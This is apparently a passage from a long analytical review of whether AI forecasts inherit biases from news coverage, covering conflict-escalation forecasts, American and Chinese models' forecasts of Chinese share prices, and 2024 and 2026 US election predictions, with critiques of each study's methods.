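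Overall, false alarms were less common in countries with heavier news coverage. If heavy coverage simply made a danger seem more common, false alarms should be concentrated in places like Israel and Iran. A few results do fit that pattern, such as Llama predicting an escalation in Israel every month when only one month in 30 had one. There are at least two plausible reasons for the overall trend.

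Violent countries tend to have low attention ratios, so a model that answers yes for every country it associates with war will answer yes most often in the under-covered tier, even if the amount of coverage has no effect on it. Grouping errors by amount of coverage is a sensible test for news bias in general, but here it requires comparing countries that are about equally violent. Myanmar and Ukraine come closest. Each had a severe war and three escalations in 30 months, and Ukraine got about 15 times as much coverage per event. Llama answered yes every month for both countries, while GPT-4o answered yes 30 times for Myanmar and about 14 times for Ukraine. GPT-4o's answers are therefore consistent with thin coverage leading to more yes answers and Llama's are not, but one pair of countries isn't enough to settle the question.

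The other possible reason is that the mix of stories about a country matters, not their number. English-language readers rarely hear about the Central African Republic unless there is fighting, whereas articles about Israel or Poland also cover elections, business and football. A model might therefore associate the Central African Republic almost entirely with war. This would still be a kind of attention bias, since the quiet months there go unreported, but the attention ratio can't detect it. Measuring it would require the share of each country's coverage that is about violence, which Nemkova did not calculate.

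Nemkova also acknowledges that the study can't establish a causal link to training data, because neither developer has published enough about what it trained its model on.

### Giving the models conflict data

To check whether a lack of information explained the models' alarmist forecasts, Nemkova added three monthly event counts from ACLED to each prompt and repeated the test. F1 fell in the under-covered and mid-covered tiers and rose only in the over-covered tier, where it had started near zero. Nemkova takes this as evidence that the problem lies in what the models learned in training and that better prompts won't solve it.

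The event counts look more helpful when judged by how often the models said yes. With the counts, Llama said yes in 30% of cases instead of 69%, and GPT-4o in 23% instead of 41%, much closer to the true rate of 20%. The large differences between tiers almost disappeared. Llama's share of correct answers rose from 44% to 62%, and GPT-4o's from 59% to 64%. F1 still fell because it rewards saying yes often. In this test, always answering yes scores 0.333, compared with about 0.286 for tossing a coin.

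The event counts removed most of the models' over-prediction of escalation but didn't help them pick the right months. When GPT-4o answered yes, it was right 16% of the time, slightly worse than choosing months at random. This is not very surprising, because the counts were out of date, covering the three months before the regression's observation window. They also listed events when the question was about deaths, and they did not include the baseline. Results varied widely by country. GPT-4o predicted all three escalations in Myanmar with only five yes answers, but none of the seven in DR Congo.

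In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) later asked the same two models a nearly identical question with a 14-day horizon about Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. This time, each prompt included 60 days of conflict statistics, economic and social indicators, and the scores of two statistical models. Of the 310 cases, 65 were escalations. GPT-4o answered no almost every time and correctly predicted one escalation. Llama predicted none of the escalations in Myanmar, although it had answered yes for that country every month when it had no data.

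This reversal is evidence that training had not fixed the models' assessment of a country. It seems more likely that they default to the same answer when uncertain, and that the prompt determines whether that answer is yes or no.

Nemkova and Indukuri then tried to correct this tendency. In their main method, the model reviews its first forecast, identifies the kind of uncertainty involved, and gets an instruction suited to it, such as comparing the sources if they conflict. Llama's recall rose from 38% to 68% and its F1 from 0.278 to 0.379. Choosing the instruction at random gave an F1 of 0.338, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The main method also brought little benefit in 12 other countries.

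Giving Llama a detailed file of conflict data did not improve its probabilities. After a statistical correction, its Brier score was 0.165 or 0.166 in every version of the experiment. Answering 21%, the true rate of escalation, to every question would also have scored 0.166.

Language models may still slightly improve a good statistical forecast. Tiwari and colleagues combined a statistical forecast with forecasts from four models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and two Llamas, on 72 questions about ACLED data. The models were given no news. The Brier score improved from 0.155 to 0.149, but the confidence interval for the gain includes zero.

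### Giving the models news

Unlike these tests, *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) gave a model news to read. It asked GPT-4 to estimate deaths in the coming month for five countries between 2020 and 2024. In one condition, GPT-4 had only the country and the month. In the other, it also had a summary of news from the previous three months, scores for the tone of the articles, and weekly death counts for the past 12 weeks. The table shows the average size of the error, in deaths per month.

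| | Without news and data | With news and data |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 447 | 447 |
| Sudan | 513 | 518 |
| Somalia | 326 | 363 |
| Israel | 218 | 94 |
| Iran | 176 | 97 |

The error fell by about half in Israel and Iran, the two of the five countries that Nemkova's later study puts in the over-covered tier. It did not fall in the other three. One natural reading is that retrieved news helps most where there is plenty of it, and that poorly covered countries do not benefit.

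The numbers are unreliable. Ethiopia's results are identical with and without news on every measure, which is very unlikely if GPT-4 produced two separate sets of forecasts. GPT-4's results for Israel with news are also identical to those of another model, Llama-2, without news. At least one of those entries must be a mistake, and if it is GPT-4's, the improvement for Israel may not exist. That leaves Iran as the only clear gain, and even there, GPT-4's accuracy at directly predicting whether the conflict would escalate, ease or stay the same fell from 47% to 34%.

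The design also can't show whether the news or the death counts helped, because GPT-4 always got both together. The average size of the errors doesn't show whether GPT-4 predicted too many deaths or too few. It may have expected too many in Iran until the death counts corrected it, which would fit a model that exaggerates danger, but the published results can't confirm that.

### Newer models

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o are far behind the best models of late 2026, and forecasting systems now usually search the web. Murphy (2026) built such a system around Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* and tested it on 400 ForecastBench questions, 40 of them about ACLED data. The system could not query ACLED directly, so it relied entirely on web search for these questions. Uneven coverage should matter most in this situation, because a search about a neglected war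 may return very little.

Depending on its questions, a test like this can easily penalize alarmist forecasts or fail to reveal them. Half of the questions asked whether a type of violence would rise above its average for the past year, which happened in five of 20 cases. The other half asked about tenfold rises, including one in deaths in Finland, and none of those happened. Answering zero to all 40 would give a Brier score of 0.125. A model that ignored the news would therefore score well, unlike one that tended to predict dramatic events. Forty questions spread over 30 countries are also too few to compare well-covered wars with neglected ones.

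Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, by contrast studied one of the most heavily covered conflicts of the year, the war that began with US and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and gave several models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the news published before each one. The collection came from 12 outlets and grew from 158 articles to 1,787, though older articles dropped out once the prompt was full.

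The models responded differently to heavy war coverage, and more coverage did not seem to simply produce more alarming forecasts. Just before the first strikes, the articles described both a huge military build-up and progress in talks in Geneva. When asked whether the US might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to the talks. Claude gave diplomacy a much lower probability, on the grounds that the build-up had made restraint politically difficult. In the early days, the models tended to predict that the conflict would be contained quickly, and they shifted to predicting a longer war only as the fighting continued.

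However, the study is mostly a close reading of the models' explanations, and it follows a single crisis that did become a war, so a model that always expected war would have looked perceptive. Testing whether heavy coverage causes false alarms would also require crises that were covered heavily for weeks but did not lead to war.

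## American and Chinese models judging Chinese companies

In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) found that an American model was more optimistic about Chinese companies than a Chinese model was. They call this "foreign bias" because it reverses the usual tendency of human investors to favour companies from their own country. They argue that Chinese media report bad news about these companies that rarely appears in English, so the American model never learned about it. Thin English-language coverage thus seems to make a model more optimistic about companies, whereas Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o tended to expect too much violence in wars that English-language news covered thinly.

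### Forecasts for 4,978 companies

Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 the names and stock-exchange codes of 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They told the models to act as a financial analyst without looking anything up, and asked for each company's share price on 31 December 2024, its earnings per share (profit divided by the number of shares) and a short description of its business. They scored the tone of the descriptions with a dictionary of positive and negative financial words. According to the developers, the models' training data ended in June and July 2024, about half a year before the target date.

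ChatGPT's price forecasts were 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's on average, or 12.5% of the average actual price. Its earnings forecasts were 0.40 yuan higher, and its descriptions were more positive. Signed error works the same way for these forecasts in yuan as it does for probabilities. The paper doesn't give each model's average forecast, so the approximate figures below are calculated from its combined averages and the gaps between the models.

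| Average, in yuan | Actual | DeepSeek R1 | ChatGPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 19.28 | 19.55 | 21.97 |
| Earnings per share | 0.59 | 0.77 | 1.17 |

Both models were too optimistic, ChatGPT much more so. Its average signed error on price was about +2.7 yuan, against +0.3 for DeepSeek.

For individual companies, both models were often far off. Zhang (2026), in a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, calculated that DeepSeek's price forecasts missed by an average of 8.8 yuan in either direction. ChatGPT's missed by about 1.1 yuan more. The paper reports that ChatGPT's earnings errors were 68% larger than DeepSeek's, but the figures imply that even DeepSeek missed by 2.7 yuan on average. That is hard to reconcile with average earnings of 0.59 yuan, unless the researchers rescaled the errors.

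Zhang also objects that all the main forecasts were for a single date. The main Shanghai index rose 12.9% in the second half of 2024. If the market had stayed flat, DeepSeek would probably also have looked clearly too optimistic, and after a bigger rally ChatGPT's average might have been about right. But the gap between the two models' forecasts doesn't depend on what the market did.

### Where the coverage was missing

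Cao and colleagues counted articles about each company from June 2022 to June 2024 in two databases, one of Chinese financial media and one of outlets such as the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and Reuters. Coverage differed much more in volume than in tone. The average company had 26.9 articles in the Chinese database and 1.7 in the American one, while about 54% of the Chinese articles were negative, compared with 47% of the American ones.

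Wang, Cao and Yi (2026), in slides on *When LLMs Go Abroad*, give the example of Hubei Wuchangyu, a company that China's securities regulator criticised for improper accounting and misleading annual reports. A search on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, found many articles about the violations. A Google News search found one generic article that didn't mention them.

To measure such gaps, the researchers calculated (*C* − *U*) / (*C* + *U*) for each company, where *C* is the number of negative articles in Chinese media and *U* the number in American media. A company with 14 negative Chinese articles and one negative American article scores 13 / 15, or 0.87. A score of 1 means only Chinese media published negative articles about the company. The researchers scored positive articles the same way, then estimated how the difference between the models' forecasts changed with each score.

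| ChatGPT's forecast minus DeepSeek's, in yuan | Share price | Earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Negative-news score of 0 | +0.3 | +0.30 |
| Negative-news score of 1 | +3.0 | +0.43 |
| Positive-news score of 0 | +4.4 | +0.47 |
| Positive-news score of 1 | −0.7 | +0.30 |

The price forecasts fit the explanation well. ChatGPT was more optimistic than DeepSeek where American media missed the bad news, and slightly more pessimistic where they missed the good news. The paper says the earnings forecasts reversed in the same way, but in its estimates the gap between the models only shrank to 0.30 yuan and stayed positive. Most of that gap was present regardless of coverage, so something else must also contribute to it.

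Even the price pattern could arise without bias. If ChatGPT's forecasts were 12% too high for every share, the error in yuan would be largest for expensive shares, and companies with expensive shares may get different coverage. The researchers controlled for company size, profitability and other traits, but those controls adjust both models' forecasts equally, so they can't rule this out. Measuring the gap as a percentage of the share price would have been a better check.

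Two further comparisons support the explanation. The gap was about 30% smaller for prices and 55% smaller for earnings among Chinese companies that also trade on an American exchange, which publish more in English and get more attention from the American press. There was no significant gap for 5,844 American companies, which makes sense if both models learned from plenty of English-language news. *Location Not Found* (2026) found that Chinese models also rely on American material. It tested 32 models, including DeepSeek R1, on questions whose answers differ by country. American answers made up 26% of the answers in the data but 50% of those the models gave.

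### Invented companies

To check whether ChatGPT simply gives higher forecasts for any company with a Chinese name, the researchers replaced the names of 100 companies with invented Chinese-sounding ones. ChatGPT's price forecasts for these companies were 0.2 yuan lower than DeepSeek's and its earnings forecasts were 0.08 yuan higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Although the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the price difference, roughly −0.8 to +0.4 yuan, lies well below the 2.4 yuan difference found for real companies.

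Alpha Architect, an investment website, says the invented companies had balanced media coverage, but they had no coverage at all. The test shows that a Chinese name alone doesn't make ChatGPT more optimistic than DeepSeek, but not what happens when both countries' media cover a company equally well.

Zhang finds it troubling that the models produced forecasts for companies that don't exist, because their forecasts for real companies may also depend little on what they learned about those companies. The test would also miss a difference in post-training that affects only companies a model recognises. For example, DeepSeek might have learned a caution about well-known Chinese shares that it wouldn't apply to an unfamiliar name.

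### Adding the Chinese news

In the most direct test, Cao and colleagues kept the same models but added summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company, good news and bad, to the prompt and asked both models to base their forecasts on them. ChatGPT's price forecasts fell by 3.2 yuan on average and its earnings forecasts by 0.38 yuan, and it was no longer significantly more optimistic than DeepSeek on either. Its price forecasts went from about 2.7 yuan too high on average to 0.5 yuan too low.

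This is good evidence that the added articles changed the forecasts, but it doesn't prove that bad news was the reason. Financial articles often mention share prices and profits, which the original prompt left out. A model told that a share trades at 15 yuan is less likely to guess 25. The researchers could have separated these explanations by giving ChatGPT only the June share price, or only the positive articles. They also don't report whether the news made forecasts for individual companies more accurate.

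DeepSeek's price forecasts changed by 0.002 yuan on average after the news was added, with a standard error of the same size, which suggests that hardly any of them moved. Cao and colleagues infer that DeepSeek already knew the news. But it may instead have ignored the articles, and even a model that knew most of their contents might be expected to revise some forecasts after reading about 27 summaries per company. The results for the tone of the descriptions are inconsistent. One table shows almost no difference between the models after the news was added, while another implies that ChatGPT had become clearly more negative than DeepSeek.

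The researchers also argue that the Chinese news must have been absent from ChatGPT's training text. If ChatGPT had learned it weakly, they reason, its earlier beliefs would have limited the effect of the new articles, and some of the gap would have remained. This argument seems too strong, because dozens of summaries, with an instruction to rely on them, could easily override a weak memory.

### The three conditions for inheritance

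The study is weakest on the first condition, that the news is distorted relative to an independent record, because it compares American news with Chinese news, which is not neutral either. Da, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of One Price*, searched Baidu for the risks that the shipping company COSCO faced abroad, and eight of the first 20 results were positive stories. They attribute such results partly to censorship. Chinese coverage may therefore also leave out some bad news. If so, American coverage is even further from the truth than the comparison suggests. A better test would compare the news with regulators' penalties or later profit warnings.

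The evidence for the second condition is better, because ChatGPT's forecasts were too high on average, as one would expect if it lacked bad news. However, the researchers showed only that the difference between the two models was largest where the negative-news gap was largest. They didn't check whether the same was true of ChatGPT's errors against actual prices.

The evidence for the third condition is stronger here than in the study of the Ukraine war. Adding sources removed the entire average excess in ChatGPT's price forecasts, whereas it moved the Ukraine forecasts by a few tenths of a percentage point. But the researchers added the news to the prompt, so the test shows that ChatGPT's forecasts respond to Chinese news and doesn't explain why they were too high without it. DeepSeek is only a rough substitute for a second ChatGPT trained on different news, since the two models differ in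 many other ways.

### Other differences between the models

One difference is that Chinese content rules require developers to moderate their chatbots thoroughly enough to satisfy the authorities, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026) reports that when researchers got Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe its guidelines for a question about China's reputation, it listed being "positive and constructive" and avoiding negative statements. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found more Chinese state narratives in DeepSeek R1's answers than in those of ChatGPT o3-mini-high, especially in Chinese-language answers.

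If such rules affected share-price forecasts, they would probably make DeepSeek more optimistic about Chinese companies. It was less optimistic, so the rules are unlikely to have caused the gap and may have made it smaller. Training text can have a similar political effect. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that state-controlled media in the training data influence how models answer political questions. Learning from more Chinese text could make a model more favorable to China's government but more pessimistic about its companies.

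Post-training could also make one model generally more optimistic than another, but then the gap should have appeared for American companies too. A difference specific to China is harder to rule out. Zhang suggests that DeepSeek may have adapted to its many Chinese users, while ChatGPT has had less exposure to them. *One Advisor for the Whole World* compared portfolio advice across 21 countries and found that it varied with the model and hardly at all with the country. Zhang tested models from only one developer in each country, so the gap could reflect a difference between OpenAI and DeepSeek rather than one between America and China. Zhang asks for tests of other American and Chinese models.

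### Later models and web search

The newest model in the study is ChatGPT-5 nano, a small model that, like DeepSeek R1, reasons before it answers. Its price forecasts were 1.7 yuan higher than DeepSeek's and its earnings forecasts 0.18 yuan higher, a smaller but still significant gap. Asking ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 in Mandarin also reduced the gap by about a third, and most of the gap remained when the target date was moved to June 2025.

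These findings are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable and may have learned from more Chinese text. *Model Audit*, a follow-up to Waight and colleagues' work, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China in either language. But the questions were political, so the audit can't show whether the gap in company forecasts persists.

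When Cao and colleagues let ChatGPT 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 search the web, the gap between their forecasts shrank by 78% for prices and 74% for earnings. They conclude that search supplies much of the missing information. However, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after the 31 December target date, and the paper mentions no date limit on the searches. The models may have looked up that day's closing price, which would bring their forecasts together regardless of the news in their training data.

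### Why missing news can cause optimism

If a model has little news about a war to draw on, its information may be only that there is fighting. If it has little news about a company, most of its information may come from the company's own publicity and product descriptions, which tend to be favourable. This would explain why thin coverage can cause alarm about a war and optimism about a company, although neither study tested this explanation.

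The optimism also doesn't extend to China in general. *Same Claim, Different Judgment* (2026) asked 22 models to judge whether financial claims were true and found that they leaned negative when the scenario was set in mainland China and positive for the United States. A model could be negative about Chinese finance in general and still overrate a particular company because it never learned about that company's accounting scandal.

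Human investors seem to make the same mistake when they lack foreign news. Da and colleagues studied Chinese companies whose shares trade both in Hong Kong and on the mainland, where censorship limits access to foreign news. Mainland investors usually pay more for shares in the same company. After China first approved chatbots for public use in August 2023, this premium fell by 4.8% for companies with a lot of business abroad, relative to similar companies with less. It fell by 8.8% among those that had received more negative foreign coverage. Da and colleagues think the chatbots gave investors bad news they couldn't easily find before. In their tests, 47.5% of the websites the Chinese chatbot Kimi used were blocked on the mainland. They couldn't observe which investors used chatbots, and the main comparison covered only 66 companies, so the cause is uncertain.

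## The 2024 US presidential election

During the 2024 campaign, language models greatly overestimated how many voters liked Kamala Harris, and one published forecast gave her a 95% chance of beating Donald Trump. Both errors favoured Harris, as they would if AI forecasters had inherited a left-leaning slant from the news. But both come from a single election, and neither research team examined the news that the models had learned from or retrieved.

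### Opinions, beliefs, forecasts and sources

Arguments about political bias in AI often run four things together.

| | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| A model's opinions | Should the government tax wealth? | Nothing, as there is no agreed correct answer |
| Its beliefs about public opinion | What share of voters like Harris? | Polls |
| Its forecasts of who wins | Will Harris win Pennsylvania? | Election results |
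| The slant of the news it read | Do the articles favour one party? | A balanced set of articles |

A bias in one row doesn't imply a bias in the next. A loyal party member can expect their own party to lose, and a model with left-leaning opinions could still forecast elections accurately.

### Predicting the favourability polls

The evidence about Harris's popularity comes from *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026). The paper uses a public dataset from *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. One question asked the models to predict what percentages of voters in an exit poll would report a favourable opinion of a candidate, report an unfavourable one, or not answer.

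Some models refused or gave unusable answers, which left nine set-ups for each candidate, some of which used web search. Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five ordinary polls drawn at random from an archive: Ipsos in July, ABC News/Ipsos and Quinnipiac in August, Gallup in September and CNN in October.

All nine set-ups overestimated Harris. The polls were close to an even split, but the median prediction was about 60% favourable. Many models predicted 60 to 80%, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o averaged well above 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro with web search came closest to the polls.

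The errors for Trump were smaller, mostly 5 to 10 percentage points. The predictions were too low compared with Quinnipiac and Gallup and too high compared with the other three polls. Quinnipiac and ABC News/Ipsos polled on the same five days, so their results for Trump must have differed by more than ten points. This may be partly because Quinnipiac surveyed likely voters and ABC News/Ipsos surveyed all adults.

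Web search didn't consistently reduce the error for Harris, even though current polls were easy to find online. Models with search changed their answers more often but kept the same lean. Retrieved news is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the lean.

### What might explain the error for Harris

Parikh and colleagues say the pattern resembles a left-leaning bias, but they caution against calling it ideology. The question measured the models' estimates about voters rather than the models' own preferences, and the models may have reproduced a skew in their training data. The results also depend on the choice of polls. The error was much larger for Harris than for Trump, which suggests that the models had different amounts of information about the two candidates.

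That last point seems the most important. A general lean towards Democrats should make predictions for Trump too low, but they were lower than only two of the five polls. Trump had been in the news constantly for a decade, while Harris became the nominee in August 2024, after all of these models had been released.

A lack of information doesn't explain why the guesses were too high, though. Parikh and colleagues quote an answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that gave Harris 42% and described this as a slight improvement on "current polls". A model that repeated those older polls would have guessed too low. Perhaps models give favourable answers by default about politicians they have less information on, or perhaps their developers trained them to avoid criticising candidates.

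Parikh and colleagues analysed only Harris and Trump, but the dataset contains the same question about Joe Biden. He would make a useful comparison because he is a Democrat with decades of news coverage. If the models favour Democrats, they should have overestimated Biden too, whereas if the problem was thin coverage of Harris, their forecasts for him should have been about right.

The size of the error also needs rechecking. Cen and colleagues compared the models' predictions for all voters with their separate predictions for Harris voters and Trump voters. If a model predicts that 90% of Harris voters, 10% of Trump voters and 50% of all voters like Harris, its predictions imply an even race. On questions about the candidates, GPT-4o's answers implied that voters as a whole were closer to Trump's supporters than to Harris's. That is hard to reconcile with an average prediction, from the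 same dataset, that over 80% of all voters liked Harris.

The winner implied by GPT-4o's answers also changed with the topic. Its answers about education, immigration and climate change implied a Harris win, while its answers about how well the federal government was working implied a Trump win. On some questions, no mix of Harris and Trump voters could produce its prediction for all voters. GPT-4o therefore doesn't seem to have had one consistent belief about the electorate that could be called slanted.

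### A state-by-state forecast

Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick (2024) forecast the result itself in *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I*, dated 4 November 2024, the day before the election. The main text doesn't name the model that made the forecast, although it mentions GPT-4o when discussing how outdated training data can be.

The researchers asked the model what percentage of the vote each candidate would win in each state, as a whole number. They used the probability it assigned to every number from 0 to 100, rather than the single number it gave. They calculated Harris's chance of winning a state as the chance that a number drawn from her distribution would be higher than one drawn from Trump's. Combined across states, the forecast was 303 electoral votes for Harris and 235 for Trump, with a 95% chance that Harris would win. Trump won by 312 to 226.

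Bradshaw and colleagues report that the model's forecasts leaned towards Democrats in swing states but not in states that one party was sure to win. This doesn't show that the model treated swing states differently, because a two-point error in every state would change the predicted winner only where the race was close.

The same method reproduced the 2020 state results to within half a point on average, but those results were probably in the training data. The researchers also tried invented contests between five Democrats and five Republicans. The model mostly favoured the Democrats, except in contests based on Trump's 2016 win. The lean was therefore not specific to Harris, but the invented contests have no real results to show whether it was an error.

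### Why fifty states are not fifty tests

The 95% figure is too high partly because Bradshaw and colleagues treated the states as independent. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance in each of seven swing states and needs four of them. The chance of winning at least four is 87% if the states are independent, but 70% if they all go the same way.

Real states are somewhere in between. A late scandal or a rise in prices affects voters everywhere, so a forecaster who is too favourable to Harris in Michigan will probably be too favourable in Wisconsin as well. For measuring an average error, *N* states with a correlation of *r* between any two states' errors are worth

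*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) · *r*)

independent states. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, that is 50 / 25.5, or about two. Adding more states could never raise it above two.

One election can't prove that a forecaster has a partisan bias. In a given year, one party usually does better than the evidence suggested, so even a neutral forecaster will usually err towards the other. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) argues that presidential elections are too rare to show which forecasters are good. The paper is about statistical forecasts, but AI forecasts have the same problem.

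### Left-leaning opinions

Researchers have studied the political opinions of language models much more than their election forecasts, and most studies find that the models lean left. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave open models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek R1, the 38 policy statements from a popular German voting-advice website. They used the answers to place each model on a scale from the left to the right of the German parliament. Every model was left of centre, by 9% on average for the smallest and 22% for the largest.

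The size of the lean depends on how researchers measure it. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the lean may be an artefact of questionnaires that force a model to choose between fixed answers. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compared models' answers to standard political questionnaires with their answers on 48 real Swiss referendums and found that they were more centrist on the referendums.

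Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that post-training causes the lean. Developers train assistants to be harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech and exclusion, which are also progressive concerns. Honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Developers' guidelines don't give similar weight to values that conservatives emphasise, such as loyalty and authority. Hagendorff concludes that any model trained this way will lean left, and that it is a mistake to call this a bias.

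This argument relies on evidence, summarised in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), that base models are politically fairly neutral. But Ceron and colleagues found that most base models they tested already matched the stances in their left-leaning training data. Pre-training and post-training may both contribute, since the imbalance was even greater in OLMo 3's post-training data, where left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in one set and 4.5 to 1 in another.

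The opinion studies and the argument about post-training don't establish whether forecasts are slanted. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) points out that most of these studies measure preferences rather than predictions about facts. Training a model to support inclusion would not obviously lead it to predict that Democrats will win Pennsylvania, and training it to be honest might even make its forecasts more accurate.

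A model's opinions are more likely to affect forecasts when a researcher has it simulate individual voters and counts their votes. In *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026), 97% of the simulated moderate voters chose progressive candidates before the researchers corrected for bias. South Korea has so many moderates that conservatives could never have won in the uncorrected simulation. An AI forecaster that estimates probabilities directly doesn't have this problem, at least not in such an obvious form.

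### Which outlets newer models cite

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested whether stored notes about a user change which sources a model cites. Its results without notes also show which outlets newer models tend to cite first. In October 2026, Hagar asked six models five questions about the coming midterm elections, including which party would win the Senate. The models were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For each question, they could use the same ten articles: three each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, and one containing a false claim or conspiracy theory.

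Hagar scored the first three articles each answer cited by subtracting the number of left-leaning articles from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number cited. A score of −0.33 means one more left-leaning than right-leaning article among the three. With no notes about the user, all six models had average scores below zero, from −0.10 for Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A note saying that the user was a Republican moved the score 0.12 to the right on average.

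This may reflect the relevance of the articles rather than a political preference. For three of the questions, AI systems had cited too few right-leaning articles in the data used to choose the rest, so Hagar searched separately for more, and these may have been less relevant. Citing an outlet also doesn't mean its slant affects the forecast, especially if models make little use of publisher labels. Hagar recorded which articles the models cited but didn't score their answers on who would win the Senate.

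### The 2026 midterms

The Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November 2026. Nobody appears to have published scored AI forecasts of these elections. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) scored eight election forecasters and the prediction markets, but no AI forecaster. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (Good Judgment, 2026) provides a good human benchmark. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 Senate races and Polymarket scored 0.101, on the provisional assumption that the Democrat would win Alaska.

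Two informal polls of models about the midterms found no consistent lean towards Democrats. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots, including Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to read polls and betting markets before answering. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without those sources, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate, an error in the opposite direction from 2024. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, three of 23 models chose Democrats for both chambers, none chose Republicans for both, and the rest expected a split. Both polls collected single answers rather than probabilities, and at least one model in Opper's poll seems to have misunderstood the question.

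A forecaster that always leaned towards Democrats would have looked biased in 2024 and skilful in 2026. A forecaster that gave the Democrats a 50% chance of winning the Senate in 2026 would have had a Brier score of 0.25 on that question. Adding ten percentage points out of partisanship alone would have improved the score to 0.16.

### Swapping the parties

A better test would ask about many races, with each party favoured equally often. For every race where the Democrat leads the polls by three points two weeks before the vote, it would include one where the Republican does. Otherwise, a forecaster that stays too close to 0.5 could look partisan. If Democrats were likely to win most of the races, its forecasts would be too low for Democrats even if it treated both parties alike.

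Each race needs two questions, whether the Democrat will win and whether the Republican will. Suppose the answers are 0.65 and 0.45 and nobody else can win. They add up to 1.10, and the extra 0.10 is yes-bias. If it affected both answers equally, it raised each by 0.05, so the corrected probability for the Democrat is 0.60. A researcher can average the Democrats' corrected probabilities across races and subtract the share of races that Democrats won. A positive result means the forecasts leaned Democratic.

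The order of the candidates' names should vary too. *FlockVote* (2025), a simulation of the 2024 election, found that listing the candidates in a different order could change a simulated voter's choice. Refusals should also be counted, because a model can refuse a question about one candidate but answer it about the other. In the 2024 data, Claude 3 Haiku refused to predict Harris's favourability but gave an answer for Trump.

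*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorted 395 markets by the party that had to win for a bet to pay out. Many of those bets depended on the same contest between Trump and Harris, so their outcomes moved together. A test for slant therefore needs many separate elections. Suppose that a forecaster's average error has a standard deviation of 20 points across elections for reasons unrelated to slant. To detect a true slant of 5 points at two standard errors, a researcher would need (2 × 20 / 5)² = 64 elections, or 256 years of US presidential elections. Adding elections in other countries would help, as would adding questions about court rulings, confirmation votes and legislation, which don't all depend on the same national mood.

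A quicker version of the test uses invented races that are identical except for the party labels, so any consistent difference between the forecasts must come from the labels. That difference isn't necessarily an error. Polls underestimated Trump's support in 2016 and 2020, so a forecaster might reasonably give a Republican a slightly higher chance than a Democrat with the same polling lead. Only real outcomes can show whether this adjustment is justified.

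To test whether news causes a partisan lean in the forecasts, researchers would run every pair without articles, with a balanced set, with mostly left-leaning articles and with mostly right-leaning ones. The articles should describe the same events, so that the sets differ mainly in framing. Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets choose similar topics, at least when they cover causes of death. If the forecasts moved towards whichever party the articles favoured, that would be direct evidence for the retrieval route. A lean without any articles would have to come from the model or the prompt. Running the test on both the base and chat versions of an open model would show whether post-training had added to it.

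## Do different models share the errors people make?

Spiro argues that language models inherited their forecasting errors from people. The three models in that study overestimated the chance of a yes and tended to be wrong on the same questions. But unbiased models could easily be wrong on the same questions just as often, and the comparison with human errors is based on five data points.

### Three models and a crowd

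The 568 questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one community forecast. Each question had forecasts from at least 20 people and a yes-or-no answer that became known between 2019 and 2025. In 2025, Spiro gave each model the title and background of every question and asked for a single number with no explanation.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Metaculus crowd |
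|---|---|---|---|---|
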